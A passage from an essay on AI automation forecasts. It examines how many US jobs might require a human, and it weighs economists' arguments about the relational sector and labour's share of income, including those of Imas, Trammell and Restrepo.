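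After the forecasts are in, the organisers should ask the other two groups which jobs they left out and why. They should also ask whether a world in which machines could do every job, but employers had kept their human staff, counts as FAOL. Anyone who answers no was forecasting adoption. Asking these questions earlier would draw attention to distinctions that respondents might otherwise miss.

The HLMI question needs the same three versions, because the gap between the dates is what matters. Both groups should also receive the same assumption about science, and a random half of each group should consider particular occupations first. The organisers could then measure the effects of disruption and question order in one survey.

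The FAOL question had 774 respondents in 2023, which would give about 258 for each version of the clause. That is probably enough to detect a shift of several decades. The organisers found the 48-year change between 2022 and 2023 statistically significant in a test on about half of the answers, even though only 202 people had answered in 2022. Detecting a shift of five or ten years would require a much larger survey.

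It would also be worth asking a few dozen people both questions and showing them the result. If most of those who put FAOL decades after HLMI changed one of their dates after seeing the conflict, the gap would mainly be due to wording. Those who kept both dates would have to explain which premise they rejected or what they thought the two definitions exempted.

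## How much work the exceptions could cover

One occupation that may require a human, such as the priesthood, is enough to raise the question of whether machines could take over every occupation. Workers and economists have more reason to ask how many such jobs there are, which depends almost entirely on whether nursing and teaching count.

### Counting the jobs

American employers had 155.5 million wage and salary jobs in May 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The bureau's broader count, which includes the self-employed, was 170 million for 2024.

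A narrow list of jobs that need a human might include clergy, athletes, judges and legislators. Legislators hold about 27,600 of the 170 million jobs. If we assume the other three groups together hold 600,000, which is probably an overestimate, the list covers about 0.4% of employment.

A wide list adds nursing, childcare, teaching and therapy. In May 2025 the US had 3.4 million registered nurses, about 650,000 practical nurses, 4.3 million home health and personal care aides, and 9.1 million people in teaching and library jobs, for a total of about 17.4 million. Another two million for childcare workers and therapists, again a rough allowance, brings the total to 19.4 million, or 12.5% of wage and salary jobs. The figures leave out nannies whom families employ directly and many self-employed therapists, but they include librarians, whom many people would leave off the list.

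Alex Imas uses a still wider list of education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services, which by his count employ nearly 50 million Americans, or about 30% of workers. He counts whole sectors, so the figure presumably includes jobs that patients don't ask for a human to do, such as hospital accounting.

If machines could do none of the work in the jobs on the wide list, they could never reach even a 90% milestone. But most of a nurse's shift, for example, doesn't seem to need a human, so it makes more sense to ask how much of the listed work would have to need one to put a milestone out of reach. The table assumes that machines do everything outside the list and that every job counts equally.

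| List | Share of US jobs | Share of the listed work that must need a human to block a 90% milestone | Share needed to block a 99% milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.4% | Even all of it is too little | Even all of it is too little |
| Wide | 12.5% | More than 80% | More than 8% |
| Imas's sectors | About 30% | More than a third | More than about 3% |

Keeping patients company, comforting children and similar work could easily take up more than 8% of the time of people on the wide list, but could hardly take up 80%. The exceptions are therefore unlikely to block a 90% milestone but quite likely to block a 99% one. Any human-only work blocks a 100% milestone, unless the definition excludes such work, as the Expert Survey's clause does.

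The result would be different if we counted occupations instead of jobs, because the country's 4.3 million home health and personal care aides would then count as one occupation, the same as its 5,030 gambling managers.

Employment in the jobs on the wide list is also growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that the US will add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that the bureau expects 847,300 more home health and personal care aides, equal to about one in seven of the added jobs. This growth is weak evidence that people prefer human carers, because no machine can yet do most of an aide's work and the US population is getting older.

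### Why the human sector might grow

Today's employment figures would be a poor guide if people spent their money very differently once machines made most things cheap. Economists disagree about whether people would then spend a larger or smaller share of their money on human services.

The economist Anton Korinek has used the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people keep for humans although machines could do it. The term suggests an attachment to the past, which might fade as new generations grow up with machines. Such jobs fit awkwardly into his model with Donghyun Suh, which Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) summarises. The model ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines take over increasingly complex ones, but hearing a confession would stay human for reasons unrelated to its complexity.

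Imas is more hopeful. He expects demand for human work to grow as people get richer, and Imas sets out an argument with roughly these steps:

1. AI makes automated goods cheaper.
2. The same pay then buys more, so real incomes rise.
3. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on some things and a smaller share on others. Demand for goods with a high income elasticity grows faster than income. Food has a low one, because people can only eat so much.
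4. Human-made goods and human services have a high income elasticity. People want them partly because others can't have them, and a desire to have more than others is hard to satisfy.
5. Spending therefore shifts to the relational sector. Since a human is part of what this sector sells, the extra spending goes on employing people.

His precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and now employs less than 2%. Food became cheap, and Americans spent the money they saved on other things, which created jobs producing them.

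Imas is also Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, which benefits if the public believes AI will leave people with work. This is a reason to check his evidence carefully, but not to dismiss it.

His best evidence is for step 3. He cites a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimated that rising incomes account for more than 75% of structural change, the long-term shift of economies from farming to manufacturing to services, and that changes in relative prices account for only about a quarter. Imas also cites US survey data from 2022, in which the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth. The ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce.

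Step 4 has much weaker support. Comin and his colleagues explain the growth of services in general, which include banking and phone contracts as well as nursing, and few people choose a bank for contact with its staff. Machines also couldn't teach a class or diagnose an illness during most of the period these economists studied. When families spent more on schools as they got richer, they clearly wanted education, but their spending doesn't show whether they wanted a human teacher.

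Imas argues that labour's share of national income may well shrink but won't fall to zero, because the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. He has rich countries in mind, and worries more about poorer ones that depend on selling commodities to them.

The argument also holds only if people who want human services can pay for them. In an earlier essay, Imas showed that the economy could shrink if automation took away most people's wages, because the owners of the machines might already have all they wanted while displaced workers could afford very little.

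### A household whose income doubles

Suppose a household spends $60,000 a year, including $15,000 on human services such as childcare, music lessons and meals served by waiters. Its income then doubles. In Imas's account the gain comes from cheaper goods, but this example uses a pay rise to keep the arithmetic simple. The middle column of figures shows what might happen if he is right, and the last column what might happen if technology also gives the household new things to buy.

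| Annual spending | Before | Income doubles, same goods on sale | Income doubles, new machine-made goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human services | $15,000 | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| Existing machine-made goods | $45,000 | $75,000 | $45,000 |
| New machine-made goods | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Share spent on human services | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

In the middle case, the household's spending on human services triples to $45,000, but employment in those services would grow by less. If the pay of waiters and music teachers doubles along with everyone else's, $45,000 buys only as much of their time as $22,500 did before. The household therefore gets 50% more service, and if other households do the same, the sector needs 50% more workers.

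Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI and a research scholar at Stanford, worries about the last case, in which the household spends its whole pay rise on things that didn't exist before, such as a drug that adds years of good health. If the pay of human providers has doubled, the $15,000 the household still spends on them buys half as much of their time, and the sector loses half its jobs even though everyone is richer.

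### Trammell's objection

Trammell and Imas discussed the question with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026. Trammell imagined an economist in Mongolia centuries ago predicting what people would buy once machines made everything cheap. The economist might have reasoned that people could use only so much yogurt and so many yurts and horses, so they would end up spending nearly all their money on singers. In fact, people invented many other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers has stayed negligible. Trammell's central prediction is that this will happen again, though he says it could go either way.

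He makes a related criticism in a comment on Imas's essay. At any given time, the rich spend more than the poor on human performers, and this has probably been true since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet they still spend close to zero percent of their money on performers. Comparing rich and poor households in 2022 shows how people choose among the goods available that year, but not how they will choose once there are new ones. This is a strong objection to Imas's use of household surveys, and it also applies to his observation that billionaires buy handmade clothes and art.

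The objection doesn't depend on the number of machines. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy that goes to computing has fallen, according to work by the economist Chad Jones. Extra transistors became less valuable as they became more plentiful. This made Patel question an earlier intuition that trillions of robots were unlikely to earn less in total than a few billion people. If people similarly run out of uses for what robots make, they could spend most of their money on one another.

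Whether they run out depends on how quickly new uses appear, and recent experience with AI chips supports Trammell's view. Patel pointed out that an H100, a chip that companies use to run AI models, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out, because smarter models had given people more to do with it. Imas accepted the general point that if machines keep providing new kinds of goods fast enough and humans don't, labour's share of income could go to zero even while people have all the human services they want.

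Imas replied that performers are the wrong comparison. His example is a doctor who hands paperwork and phone calls to machines but still tells patients their diagnosis and supports them. Singers are also unusual because one recording can serve millions of listeners, whereas a nurse can sit with only one dying patient at a time. Rich countries have spent a growing share of their income on health care over the past century, even as machines produced many new goods to buy. But patients couldn't choose a machine doctor instead, so this trend doesn't show how much they valued a human one.

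Better data would help more than further analogies. Imas suggests asking people what they would pay for a service provided entirely by machines, and what they would pay if a human did one part. Researchers could repeat this across many services and income levels. Imas says economists don't yet have such data, so his own forecast of a large relational sector is still mostly conjecture.

### Restrepo's model

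Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more pessimistic about labour's share of income but accepts that people may keep a good deal of work. He has sat on the economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) sets out a model in which enough computing power can do any kind of work, and the amount of computing power grows without limit.

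Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and delivering goods. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows, and he suggests hospitality, the arts and judicial work as examples. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, because society has better uses for its computing power.

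Labour's share of income shrinks as the economy's computing power grows. In the long run, that share can't exceed H / (Q + H), where H is the computing power needed to reproduce everything human workers do and Q is the computing power the economy has. If H is 1 and Q is 9, workers get at most 10% of all income, and once Q reaches 999 they get at most 0.1%. Their pay doesn't have to fall for this to happen. If computing power and human skills are the only scarce resources, Restrepo finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AI.

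The model can accommodate a preference for humans, but only by raising the amount of computing power needed to replace them. Restrepo grants that a machine may lack a therapist's human touch, but argues that enough computing power could make up for this. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human if a machine matched the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. Many people would probably accept such a machine.

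A patient who prefers human therapists may still accept a machine that is good enough. But better performance doesn't help where a job has a constitutive requirement, meaning that the job is defined partly by who does it. No amount of computing power would make a machine a peer supporter or a women's tennis champion.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) shows how workers can keep a fixed share of income if machines can never do some essential task. Suppose the economy needs two kinds of work, and half of all spending goes on each, however plentiful one of them becomes. If machines can do only the first kind, workers keep half of all income no matter how much computing power there is. Bara had physical work in mind. That seems a doubtful example of something machines can never do, but the same mathematics applies to work that people will accept only from a human.

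Human-only work would protect labour's share in this way only if people kept spending a fixed share of their growing incomes on it. That seems unlikely for confession or professional tennis. It is more plausible for childcare and for company in old age, though even there a very rich family might hire all the help it wanted and spend the rest on other things. So Restrepo's conclusion, like the dispute between Imas and Trammell, depends on what people will buy when they are much richer, which is unknown.

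### Rating where people keep an advantage

These arguments are about whole sectors and kinds of work, and they don't measure how much of each job needs a person. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) tried to measure that share task by task in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, a revised version of a 2025 study.

A language model split the 19,281 tasks in O*NET into 99,157 smaller pieces, each with an estimated share of the task's time. Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated every piece against four stages of AI: older machine learning, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. They estimated how much time AI could save and whether it could finish the piece alone. They also judged whether a person kept an advantage because the work needed physical presence, personal trust, expert judgment or institutional authority.

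Institutional authority covers both legal rules, such as only a judge being able to issue a ruling, and expectations, such as having a member of the clergy officiate at a ceremony. The category therefore mixes legal requirements with some constitutive requirements and preferences.

Anthropic's model, for example, rated a person as having the advantage in 80% of the work of preparing a tax return at the first stage, which was everything except typing in the data. That share fell to 20% with reasoning models and stayed there with agents. The remaining 20% was talking to the client (12% of the time) and authorising the return (8%). A person might still talk to the client for the sake of trust and authorise the return because of the rules.

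Dominski and colleagues combined the three ratings into a score from 0 to 100 for how exposed each occupation is to AI. The average rose from 12 for older machine learning to 27 for chatbots, 36 for reasoning models and 45 for agents. Human advantage shrank most when chatbots and reasoning models arrived. The ten occupations whose scores rose least were all physical. They included dishwashers, roofers and housekeepers, but not clergy or therapists. The jobs that AI had changed least were mostly protected by a gap in machine ability, which better robots could close.

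The study is weak evidence that people will keep jobs that depend on trust or authority. The researchers told the three models that AI agents can't build trust or empathy, and can't replace people in work that requires a licence or legal authority. Any result that followed these instructions had to give people an advantage in such work. The three models ranked tasks very similarly, but they were all given the same description, so their agreement doesn't show that the description is right.

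The study's employment results depend on more than that assumption, because the researchers compared the scores with a large government survey of workers. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, occupations whose exposure rose more did not lose a significant number of jobs compared with similar occupations. But the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8% for each additional 12 points of exposure, mainly in office and customer service work. Dominski and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this. Still, total employment in these occupations hardly changed over those three years, even though AI became capable of much more of the work.

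### Employment after the milestone

The gap between capability and employment could become much larger. Suppose every American paid for an hour a day of undivided attention from a human carer, tutor or trainer. For about 340 million people, that comes to 2.4 billion hours a week, or 68 million full-time jobs of 35 hours. That is equal to more than two-fifths of current wage and salary jobs. If the customers simply wanted a person, none of these jobs would delay full automation of labor (FAOL), because of the Expert Survey's exclusion clause.

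Those 68 million people might receive only a tiny share of national income. If wages are now $60 of every $100 of income, and the economy grows a hundredfold while total wages double, wages become $120 of every $10,000, or 1.2%. Trammell and Restrepo could be right that labour's share heads towards zero even if tens of millions of people still worked and earned more than they do now. How well they lived compared with everyone else would depend largely on who owned the machines.

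Mass unemployment could also come long before FAOL. If machines did all the work in offices, shops and warehouses but still couldn't repair old plumbing, FAOL would not have arrived, though most of the people who had worked there might have no job. A forecast that FAOL will arrive in 2060 or 2116 is therefore very little help in predicting whether there will be jobs in or before that year.
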